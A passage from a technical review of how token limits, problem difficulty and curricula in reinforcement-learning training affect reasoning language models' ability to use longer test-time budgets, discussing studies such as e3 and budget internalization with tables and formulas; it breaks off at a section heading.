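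A second test reversed the ranking. On problems from all three groups, with 8,000 tokens, the easy-only model scored 54.3% and the full-mixture model 58.9%. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the choice of training problems matters mainly for extrapolation, and that someone who cares only about accuracy at the training budget should match the training problems to the test. They may be right, but the two tests used different problems as well as different budgets, so the token budget may not explain the reversal. Scoring both models on the mixed problems at 32,000 tokens would help to separate the effect of the budget from that of the problems. The AIME result also appears only as a plotted curve, without printed scores, and a lead of a few points on a 30-problem contest amounts to one or two problems.

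### How a short budget can teach a model to stop early

Setlur and colleagues attribute the full mixture's weaker extrapolation to training on hard problems with too small a token budget. If the base model typically needs more than 8,000 tokens for a problem, traces that reach that limit score 0 even if their reasoning is sound.

Suppose half of a model's traces on a problem are short, finishing in 5,000 tokens, and are right 10% of the time. The other half check and revise, need 12,000 tokens and are right 40% of the time. With a training budget of 16,000 tokens, the mean reward is 0.25, so the long traces have an average advantage of +0.15 and the short ones −0.15. Training then favours the long traces. With a budget of 8,000, every long trace is cut off and scores 0, and the mean reward falls to 0.05. The short traces now have an average advantage of +0.05 and the long ones −0.05, so training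 favours the short traces even though they are less accurate when both kinds can finish.

In this situation the negative gradient discourages long chains. A rollout that reaches the token cap has no end marker to penalise, so the update penalises every point where the model kept writing and shifts some of that probability to stopping. This follows from the update rule and is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that training on harder problems at 8,000 tokens produced overly short solutions. In their *p*ᵏ model, such training improves the best single guess but doesn't increase the number of guesses.

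The full-mixture model did better on the mixed problems at 8,000 tokens, so it hadn't just learned less. This counts against the simpler explanation that hard problems waste training steps on groups of rollouts that all fail.

### Finding the right training budget

Training on easy problems also requires a suitable token budget. Setlur and colleagues trained models on the easy group with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and compared them on AIME 2025.

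The model trained at 4,000 tokens was the best of the three when tested at 4,000, but it gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000 because it tended to stop early with a wrong answer. The model trained at 16,000 tokens scored lower than the one trained at 8,000, even when both were tested at 16,000. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to training with a single reward at the end of a very long trace, which makes the updates noisy. The 8,000-token model extrapolated best. Its accuracy kept rising up to 16,000 and even 24,000 tokens before the gains began to shrink.

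An experiment on Countdown suggests that a generous token budget early in training can also hurt later performance on harder problems. A puzzle with three numbers takes two operations to solve, and a puzzle with six takes five. Setlur and colleagues trained one model for 60 steps on three-number puzzles and then on six-number puzzles, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens throughout. A second model, trained in the same sequence but limited to 256 tokens in the first stage, did better on the six-number puzzles. Its attempts grew longer in the second stage, while the first model's attempts stopped growing. In a trace from a model trained only on three-number puzzles, no attempt at a six-number puzzle contains more than three equations.

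This kind of failure limits what a model can learn from easy problems. A model that practises on them may learn to keep trying, but it also learns how long an attempt should be, and that length can be too short for harder problems. If no attempt is long enough to contain a solution, every attempt fails, and a larger token budget only allows more failed attempts.

Setlur and colleagues therefore propose a "coupled curriculum", in which difficulty and training budget increase together. To choose the budget for the next set of problems *D*, they test the current model π on it and take

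$$B^{*}=\min\{\,B\ge B_0 \;:\; J(\pi;D,2B)\le\kappa\,J(\pi;D,B)\,\}.$$

Here *J* is the model's performance at a given token budget, and *B*₀ is a sensible minimum budget, such as its average response length. With κ = 1.2, the rule picks the smallest budget at which doubling the tokens would improve performance by no more than a fifth. If a model scored 20% at 512 tokens, 30% at 1,024 and 33% at 2,048, the rule would reject 512, because doubling it multiplies the score by 1.5, and accept 1,024, because doubling it multiplies the score by 1.1.

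They tested the rule on Countdown, training first on puzzles of three and four numbers with 256 tokens and then on puzzles of seven. The rule set the second stage's budget at 1,024 tokens. Training with that budget gave nearly the best accuracy on seven-number puzzles with 4,096 tokens at test time, and training with 2,048 was only marginally better. The coupled curriculum also beat both a curriculum that changed only the budget and training with no curriculum.

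The rule is a heuristic, and it fails on problems the model can't solve at all. If performance is zero at both budgets, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true, so the rule selects the smallest budget available. A short budget is likely to do the most harm on these problems. The rule works only if the model can already solve some of the next set of problems.

### Results of the two-stage recipe

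For their main model, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the easy group with 8,000 tokens and then on the medium and hard groups with 16,000. They tested it on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, another high-school mathematics contest, and estimated pass@k, as a percentage, from 128 attempts at each problem.

| | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@8 | AIME pass@32 | HMMT pass@1 | HMMT pass@8 | HMMT pass@32 |
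|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 35.5 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 22.2 | 39.5 | 54.9 |
| After both stages | 43.8 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 24.7 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Gain | 8.3 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

As of mid-2025, this made it the best model under 2 billion parameters that Setlur and colleagues knew of on both contests. It kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its final training budget. They also tried to lengthen traces without further training by inserting "Wait" two to eight times when a trace would otherwise have ended. That raised accuracy much less, so the extra length alone doesn't account for the improvement.

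The 8.3-point gain on AIME is substantial for a model this small, but it amounts to two and a half problems out of 30. With 128 attempts per problem, the scores are precise for these problems but much less so as estimates of how the model would do on another year's contest. Setlur and colleagues had also used AIME 2025 to compare training budgets and mixtures, so their recipe may suit that contest better than others. The smaller gain on HMMT is consistent with this.

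Setlur and colleagues cite the improvement in pass@32 as evidence that training did more than sharpen the base model. But sharpening can also raise pass@32. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, for example, raising that to 5% lifts its pass@32 from 28% to 81%. The gains also shrink as *k* grows, falling on AIME from 9.7 points at pass@4 to 2.0 at pass@32. We would expect this if training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. They did not test larger values of *k*, which they say would require more than 2,048 attempts per problem.

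AIME 2025 is not a hard set for this model in the strict sense. Before the extra training, Qwen3-1.7B already solved about two-thirds of the 30 problems at least once in 32 attempts. Training reduced the expected number left unsolved after 32 attempts from 10.4 to 9.8. Nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 could therefore have come from problems the base model could already solve in some attempts.

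The base model's history complicates the claim about length too. Qwen3-1.7B was already a reasoning model, and Setlur and colleagues note that its developers had used outputs of up to 32,000 tokens in post-training. Outputs of 32,000 tokens therefore exceeded the new training's 16,000-token limit, but not the lengths used in the model's earlier training. The new training may have taught the model to search for longer, or it may have preserved and improved an ability it already had.

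Finally, these scores come from a model that also trained on the medium and hard groups in the second stage. They therefore support starting with easy problems more than training only on them. The evidence for easy problems alone comes from the end of the first stage, when extending the test budget improved performance by more than 10%. This gave the second stage more successful traces to learn from.

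### Easy-to-hard transfer at a fixed test budget

Three other studies tested models on problems harder than those they were trained on. Their comparisons don't vary the number of tokens allowed at test time, so they can provide evidence about whether training transfers to harder problems, but not about whether allowing more tokens improves that transfer.

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 mathematics problems rated for contest difficulty on a ten-point scale. They kept the answers to 2,000 easy problems (rated 3.0 to 4.5) and withheld the answers to 18,000 harder ones (rated 5.0 to 10.0). Their method, EasyRL, first trains a model on the easy problems. The model then attempts the harder ones, and its own answers serve as labels where its attempts agree or nearly agree. It trains on these labels and repeats the process. So despite the paper's title,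 EasyRL also uses hard problems, though without their answers.

In a control run closer to this section's question, Yu and colleagues trained models with ordinary GRPO on only the 2,000 easy problems. They also trained models with GRPO on all 20,000 problems with their correct answers. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Easy problems only | All problems, correct answers | EasyRL |
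|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6% | 35.7% | 39.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 50.6% |

Training on the easy problems produced a little under half of the gain from the full set, with only a tenth of the data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because each run went through its data once, so the full set also provided ten times as much training. On AIME 2024, the benchmark most like the one in *e3*, the larger model solved one more problem after training on easy problems and the smaller model solved one fewer. Training on the full set changed each model's score by the same amount, so the AIME results don't show which problems are better to train on. All of these runs had a cap of 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for long chains of attempts.

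A puzzle with adjustable difficulty allows a cleaner test. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve a 2 × 2 Rubik's cube and set the difficulty by the number of random quarter turns in the scramble. A model trained on three-turn scrambles solved 58% of four-turn scrambles and 45% of five-turn scrambles. Wang and colleagues describe this as extrapolation to unseen complexity.

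Much of this skill came from imitation, before any reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first trained a tiny neural network to solve the cube by trial and error, and then fine-tuned the language model to imitate its solutions, with the space for reasoning left blank. After imitation alone, the model solved 89% of three-turn scrambles, and reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. Reinforcement learning without imitation reached only 14%. The results for longer scrambles don't include an imitation-only model, so the transfer may have come from either stage.

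Longer scrambles are also not always harder, because random turns can cancel out. If each turn is drawn independently, simple counting gives the share of scrambles that a solver can undo in no more turns than the training scrambles had. Wang and colleagues don't report these shares, which change how their scores should be interpreted.

| Turns in training | Turns in test | Solved by the model | Scrambles that need no more turns than in training |
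|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 43% | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 58% | 46% |
| 1 | 3 | 31% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 35% | 46% |
| 3 | 5 | 45% | 57% |

When the test scrambles had one more turn than the training scrambles, the models solved 10 to 16 percentage points more than the share that were no harder than those in training, which suggests some real transfer. With two more turns, the models solved less than that share, so their scores could come entirely from those easier scrambles. On this reading, the models learned to go about one turn further than they had practised. They could make up to 25 moves in every case, so the experiment doesn't show whether more moves or more reasoning would have taken them further.

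Planning problems gave a more consistent result. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of steps, how long each takes and which steps must come before others, and asked for the shortest time needed to finish the job. To mow a lawn, for example, a person gets the mower out (5 minutes), checks the fuel (5) and the parts (15), starts the mower (5) and mows (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the answer is 85 minutes, the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps. Each problem can be drawn as a graph with a node for each step and an edge for each ordering constraint, and its complexity is the total number of nodes and edges.

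Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them on simpler and more complex ones. GRPO improved performance on problems more complex than any in training, and by more than the three kinds of fine-tuning they compared it with. Only fine-tuning on answers without reasoning failed to help on the harder problems. Training on simple plans raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as complexity rose. The procedure is the same for large and small plans, so this is close to a best case for transfer from easy problems to harder ones.

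In the same study, Lin and colleagues wrote each planning problem in three forms: ordinary language, a graph given as a list of connections, and a piece of program code. Models trained on one form did much better on that form, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to the others. After training only on graphs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct added up the times of all the steps in an ordinary-language plan instead of looking for the longest chain.

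## Does a token limit during training stop a model from using more tokens later?

The open reasoning models in Setlur and colleagues' 2025 survey gained almost nothing on AIME 2025 beyond 16,000 tokens. Their ability to handle long text probably wasn't the obstacle, because pretraining usually covers texts two to four times as long as the token limit in later reasoning training. But the survey could not identify the cause. Most responses may have ended by 16,000 tokens, or the models may have kept writing without getting closer to an answer.

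Zavidnyi and colleagues trained models under tight token limits and compared them with their base models at many token budgets. The trained models tended to stop near their training limit, even on problems that the base models could solve by writing more.

### Ahead at the limit, behind beyond it

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. They deliberately set each training token limit below the length at which the base model usually finishes an AIME problem. At 8,000 tokens, for example, Qwen3.5-4B had finished only 5% of its AIME responses. They ran each of the six main conditions with three random seeds and tested the trained models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with three attempts at each problem.

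The table gives accuracy before and after training. The largest test budget was about 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two models.

| Model | Training cap (tokens) | Accuracy at the cap | Accuracy at the largest budget | Mean response length at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,320 → 6,220 |
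| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,850 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,110 → 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,110 → 1,970 |

After training with a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen scored 34.8 points above its base model when allowed 4,000 tokens at test time, but 30.2 points below it when allowed 64,000. The base model overtook it somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. All 18 training runs showed the same reversal, so chance differences between runs can't explain it.

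The curves flatten because responses end well before the limit, as the lengths in the last column show. The trained Qwen could have written 64,000 tokens but stopped by itself after about 5,000 on average. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this loss of scaling "budget internalization". Despite the name, they point out that their measurements can't show that the model has learned what its cap was. Training may only have made shorter responses more likely.

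A looser cap lowered the score less. In a side experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen with a cap of 16,000 tokens and a prompt that stated this limit. When tested without that statement and allowed 64,000 tokens, the model scored 65.0%, compared with 76.1% for the base model.

The effect also appeared when Qwen was trained on generated puzzles from 104 Reasoning Gym environments instead of mathematics. Trained again with a cap of 4,000 tokens, it scored 31.1 points above its base model on AIME at 4,000 tokens, but 25.0 points below it at 64,000.

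### Where shorter answers cost little

The loss was much smaller on other kinds of test. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the mathematics-trained models graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6). At 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored 76.1% on GPQA, compared with 78.3% for the base model. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 43.4% and 44.4%. The trained model used 4,560 tokens per science question, compared with 11,150 for the base model, and 8,310 per programming problem, compared with 38,320. The tighter cap of 4,000 tokens, however, lowered the score by about 9 points on each test.

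After training with a cap of 2,000 tokens, Nemotron even improved on GPQA, scoring 4.0 points above its base model with a limit of 64,000 tokens at test time. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less reasoning than AIME, and that the base models sometimes write far more than necessary.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy rises with average output length up to a point, then falls. The decline remained when the token limit at test time was doubled from 32,000 to 64,000, and most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. Shorter output after training is therefore a problem only when the lost text would have led to correct answers, as it evidently would have on AIME.

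### Forcing a model to stop or continue

A model can score well under a small token limit because it needs fewer tokens to reason, or just because it answers before reaching the limit. To distinguish these explanations, Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the base Qwen model at about 4,000 tokens, closed its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer.

On GPQA, the interruption raised the base model's score from 4.0% to 60.3% at the same total budget. The model trained with the 4,000-token cap scored 67.2%, so most of its apparent gain came from answering on time. On AIME, the interruption raised the base model's score only from 0.6% to 9.4%. The trained model scored 35.9%, so training had taught it to reach correct answers in fewer tokens on those problems.

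They then tried to restore the trained model's scaling by making it reason for longer. They removed its final answer and the marker that closes its reasoning, added "Wait", and let it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. In one trace they print, the model has already found the right answer, *xy* = 25, and part of the extra text reads "Actually I already did this twice and it's correct."

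Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop early. The interruption experiment supports the claim about compression better than the "Wait" experiment supports the claim about stopping. Inserting "Wait" four times added only about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem, for an average of roughly 7,500, while the base model averaged over 27,000. Even the base model solved only 7.8% of AIME attempts within 8,000 tokens. Inserting "Wait" is therefore a poor way to get long reasoning out of this model, but the experiment doesn't show whether 20,000 more tokens of real search would have helped.

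### Which part of training causes the loss?

To look for the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the Qwen training at a time, with the cap at 8,000 tokens. They also tried two kinds of fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on the same 60 AIME problems, now with 16 attempts at each.

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
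| None (base model) | 9.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO on DeepScaleR | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K problems instead | 20.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Nemotron-RL-Math-v2 problems instead | 43.3% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Truncated rollouts left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty for rollouts near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced answer for truncated rollouts | 7.0% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
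| No division by response length | 48.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Weak pull towards the base model | 47.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Strong pull towards the base model | 32.4% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | 7.8% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on artificially cut traces | 18.5% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

Each variant had only one training run, and the 95% confidence intervals at 64,000 tokens are roughly ±8 to 10 points. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence, but several of the differences here are much larger.

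Qwen's ability to improve with more tokens suffered most when it was trained on datasets where the token limit cut off most responses. Before training, 24% of its responses on GSM8K ran past 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% on DeepScaleR and 99% on Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. Qwen still benefited from more tokens almost as much after training on GSM8K, but after training on either of the harder datasets, it scored more than 20 points below the base model at 64,000 tokens.

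Standard GRPO already penalises unfinished rollouts, and adding a penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap made the loss worse. Leaving truncated rollouts out of the update removed the direct penalty on them, but the model still ended 19 points below its base model at 64,000 tokens.

Other groups have also had mixed results from leaving out truncated rollouts. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), doing so slowed the fall in response length during training. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that it did not improve scaling in later stages with a 32,000-token cap, and that the Skywork team decided against it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that coding models trained more steadily and reached a better final score when only some of the truncated rollouts were left out, rather than all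 or none.

This is not enough, probably because only rollouts that finish within the cap can earn a reward. Every success the model learns from is therefore short, even without a penalty on long traces.

Forcing the model to answer at the cap during training nearly eliminated the loss at 64,000 tokens, but also the gain at 8,000. When a rollout reached the cap, Zavidnyi and colleagues closed its reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, so a long trace could still earn a reward. The model therefore no longer had to learn to finish in time, but it got no such help at test time. Testing it with the same forced ending would show whether it had learned anything useful within the cap.

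Dividing by a constant instead of the response's length in GRPO made almost no difference. Division by length was a plausible cause because it also favours short correct answers over long ones.

**Distance from the base model.** Many training systems add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the base model. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty had little effect. With 0.01, it preserved much more accuracy at 64,000 tokens but cut the gain at 8,000 tokens from 41 points to 23. Setlur and colleagues also used 0.001 in *e3*, so the penalty probably doesn't explain why their models extrapolated.

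Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on its own correct traces that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, and the model could still use larger budgets. They then cut longer traces at about 4,000 tokens, forced an answer and kept the traces whose answers were correct. Fine-tuning on these reduced accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 78.8% to 40.4%. Short training examples are therefore sometimes harmless, and a model can lose its ability to use larger budgets without any reinforcement learning.

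The two methods may not do their damage in the same way. Fine-tuning on cut traces shows the model examples of breaking off mid-argument and answering, whereas GRPO does not, because a truncated rollout ends without an answer. Fine-tuning on short traces was also harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the loss that remained when truncated rollouts were left out of the GRPO update, since both methods reward only short successes. Repetition may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning collects new rollouts at every step from a model that already favours shorter responses, so a slight preference for brevity can build up over hundreds of steps. Several rounds of fine-tuning, each on new short traces from the latest model, would test this.

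### Does this contradict *e3*?

The GSM8K result fits Setlur and colleagues' claim that easier training problems preserve extrapolation. At 32,000 tokens, four times its training cap, the GSM8K-trained model still scored 5 points higher than its base model. It fell behind only at 64,000 tokens, where it scored 72.0% and the base model scored 78.8%. That gap is about four of the 60 problems and comes from a single training run, so the evidence that training on easy data loses some of the gains from extra tokens is much weaker than the evidence that it preserves most of them.

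The GSM8K run also produced a much smaller gain at 8,000 tokens, so the model may have kept its scaling partly because training changed it less, and not only because the problems were easier. The strong KL penalty similarly produced a smaller gain and a smaller loss.

The results differ more on the final models. Setlur and colleagues' model finished 8.3 points above its base model on AIME 2025, whereas Zavidnyi and colleagues' standard runs all finished well below theirs. The choice of token cap could explain much of this difference. Doubling the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens multiplied the base Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score by 1.7, but the *e3* rule allows a doubling to multiply the score by at most 1.2. If AIME stands in for the training problems, the rule would require a cap of at least 32,000 tokens, which is four to eight times what Zavidnyi and colleagues used in their main runs.

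Raising the token cap later in training may not undo the harm done by a low cap early on. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes a test on a smaller experimental model that had already learned to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning with a cap that started lower and rose in stages made the model "unlearn" long responses, and it never caught up with a version trained with a 64,000-token cap throughout. Setlur and colleagues also raise their cap in stages, but they start with easier problems, whose solutions are more likely to fit within the lower cap.

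### How much room does a problem need?

Since a cap that is generous for one problem can be far too tight for another, it makes sense to measure it against the problem. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define the relative budget as

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where *H* is the training cap and *T* is the number of tokens the base model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. If that takes 4,000 tokens on average, a cap of 8,000 gives ξ = 2.

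When ξ is far below 1, the model rarely succeeds within the cap and needs a huge number of rollouts to learn anything. When ξ is very large, the model already succeeds easily, so each training step improves it less. Wachi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO at different caps, and they found that the best range was about 1.5 to 2. Accuracy rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5.

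Using the base model's median response length in place of the average time to a solution allows a rough comparison between the theory and Zavidnyi and colleagues' datasets. An 8,000-token cap then gives ξ of about 2.1 for GSM8K (median 3,744 tokens), 0.4 for DeepScaleR (19,056) and 0.13 for Nemotron-RL-Math-v2 (60,879). These values fit the pattern of losses at large budgets but not the gains at 8,000 tokens, which were largest on DeepScaleR, where the theory would predict slow learning. The estimate is crude, partly because a model may keep writing long after it first reaches the answer and a dataset with a high median still contains some problems with short responses.

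The relative budget ξ describes how efficiently a model learns within its token cap, but is of little use for predicting its performance above the cap. The theory also assumes that earlier solutions earn a higher reward. Under that assumption, Wachi and colleagues prove that ξ grows at least linearly with the number of training rounds in one simplified mathematical model. The cap becomes less tight only because the language model learns to solve problems in fewer tokens.

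A developer who checks only familiar problems may also choose too small a cap. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the roots of polynomials, with caps that included 128, 256 and 4,096 tokens. They tested each resulting model on new polynomial problems and on mixed arithmetic, a different topic. Accuracy on polynomials peaked at a cap of 256, while accuracy on arithmetic kept rising with larger caps. The pattern persisted when every model had 4,096 tokens at test time, so the difference came from training.

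The training curves suggest why. With the smaller caps, reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to rise just as responses suddenly became shorter. The model had learned to give polynomial answers with little working, which didn't carry over to arithmetic. The test changed the topic but not the difficulty, so it is only indirect evidence about harder problems.

Xue and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why longer reasoning might generalise better, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a learner must find a rule from examples that take 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 but don't show where 2 goes. The true rule is the cycle 0 → 1 → 2 → 0. If the learner can choose any rule and applies it once, it can send 2 anywhere and still fit the examples. Now suppose it must reach each answer by applying the same step four times. With only three numbers, four steps always end on a loop, so 1 and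 2 must both be on loops. If 0 were not on a loop, the step could only leave 1 and 2 in place or swap them, and four applications would return 1 to itself instead of taking it to 2. So 0 is also on a loop, no two numbers can share an answer, and 2 must go to 0. Requiring the repeated step therefore excludes every wrong rule that fits the examples. Language models face no such strict condition, and Xue and colleagues don't claim that the benefit is universal.

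### Why the base model must run at the same budgets

The Nemotron model trained with a 2,000-token cap easily passes Wu and colleagues' test for extrapolation, since its accuracy rose from 35.9% at 2,000 tokens to 46.3% at 16,000, eight times the training cap. But its base model rose from 23.3% to 59.4% over the same range, so training made the model 13 points less accurate at 16,000 tokens. Neither the trained model's own results nor a comparison with the base model at 2,000 tokens would have shown this loss.

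Comparing how steeply the two curves rise can also mislead. A base model's curve may be steep because a small budget cuts off nearly all its responses, so its accuracy starts close to zero. On GPQA, the base Qwen rose from 30.3% at 8,000 tokens to 78.3% at 64,000, while the model trained with an 8,000-token cap rose only from 73.1% to 76.1%. Yet at 64,000 tokens, the trained model was only about 2 points behind. It is more useful to compare the models' accuracy at the largest budget someone would really use, along with the number of tokens each one spends.

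The largest token budget tested matters because the ranking of models can change at high budgets. If Zavidnyi and colleagues had stopped testing at 32,000 tokens, their GSM8K-trained model would have looked like a clear success. Setlur and colleagues' final model was still ahead of its base model at twice its last training cap, but it might not be at four or eight times the cap.

### Training for more than one budget

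If a single cap teaches a model to favour one length, a developer could vary the cap or tell the model the cap. Just stating the budget works poorly. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told the base Qwen that it had 4,000 tokens for reasoning, it still wrote 23,400 on average. A model trained with that sentence responded to it by cutting its average from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%. *BudgetThinker* (2025) uses control tokens to teach a model to follow a user's budget. Fine-tuning teaches the model what these tokens mean, and reinforcement learning then raises its accuracy at every budget tested.

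Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train for several budgets at once. They draw a budget *b*ⱼ with probability *P*ⱼ from an increasing set, cut the reasoning at that point and have a separately trained policy write an answer from what is there. The model then maximises its average reward over all the budgets:

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{answer from the first } b_j \text{ tokens})\big].$$

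Suppose the token budget is 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000, with equal probability. A trace that contains enough to answer correctly only after 12,000 tokens gets an average reward of 1/3, whereas a fixed cap of 8,000 would give it 0. A trace that reaches that point after 3,000 tokens gets 1. Training therefore rewards speed but also gives some reward for continuing when the model hasn't yet succeeded, a combination missing from Zavidnyi and colleagues' standard runs. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticizes keeping the probabilities *P*ⱼ fixed while the model improves, and proposes adjusting them during training.

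Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training on several token budgets as a promising way to keep both the gain at small budgets and the scaling at large ones, but they have not tried it. The largest of those budgets would still be a cap, so accuracy beyond it would need to be tested separately against the base model. Wu and colleagues avoid the need for very long rollouts by keeping each one within a fixed length while the total amount of reasoning grows over many rounds.

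## Is practising single skills enough, or must a model practise combining them?

A larger token budget helps only if the model can combine the extra steps correctly. Competition mathematics is a poor test of this, because nobody can list the skills an AIME problem needs or say how often a solution uses each one. The model may also have trained on similar problems before reinforcement learning began. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks from operations they defined. They know which operations each problem needs, how many steps it takes and which combinations the model has practised, so they can change one of these and hold the others fixed.

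In these studies, an atomic skill is a single reusable operation, such as deleting an item from a list, and a composite task needs several operations. Reinforcement learning on atomic skills mostly did little to improve performance on composite tasks. Training on small composite tasks helped much more, and the gains carried over to somewhat larger ones.

### How errors add up over many steps

As in the earlier example of a 20-step solution, small gains in accuracy per step can matter a great deal. If each of *t* steps is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, the whole solution is right with probability *p*ᵗ. Over 30 steps, this gives 21% at 95% accuracy per step and 74% at 99%, so drilling single steps looks like an excellent way to prepare for long problems. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*,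 turn the formula round to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s*:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For an even chance of success, this comes to about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

The formula underestimates the success rate of a model that catches its own mistakes, but it can also overestimate success. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to English words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right but had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Models also made more new mistakes when the earlier turns contained planted wrong totals.

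The planted errors did not hurt the performance of Qwen3 versions that reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in their context. But the setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have protected the models. In a single long trace, the earlier reasoning stays in context, so the result may not apply there.

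Joining steps can also be a separate skill. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links GSM8K word problems so that the answer to one supplies a number for the next. In its example, Weng earns $10 from babysitting, and Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much. Betty is $5 short, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter James writes to two friends twice a week. The model must work out how many pages he writes in a year (1,040), and only this last answer earns a reward.

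They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct either on single problems or on chains that grew from one problem to five, using the same amount of compute for each. The row for independent errors shows the untrained model's accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain.

| | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% |
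| Before training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| RL on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| RL on growing chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The untrained model solved only about half as many pairs as its accuracy on single problems would predict. Practice on single problems improved its accuracy on them but left this shortfall unchanged.

Motwani and colleagues describe the shortfall with an extra factor. If *s*ⱼ is the chance that everything is still right after problem *j*, then

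$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where σⱼ is the reliability with which the model keeps track of earlier results at that point in the chain. The scores in the table put σ₂ at 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after training on chains. Nearly all of the improvement on pairs therefore came from better tracking, which single problems gave the model no occasion to practise.

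### Practising functions one at a time or in pairs

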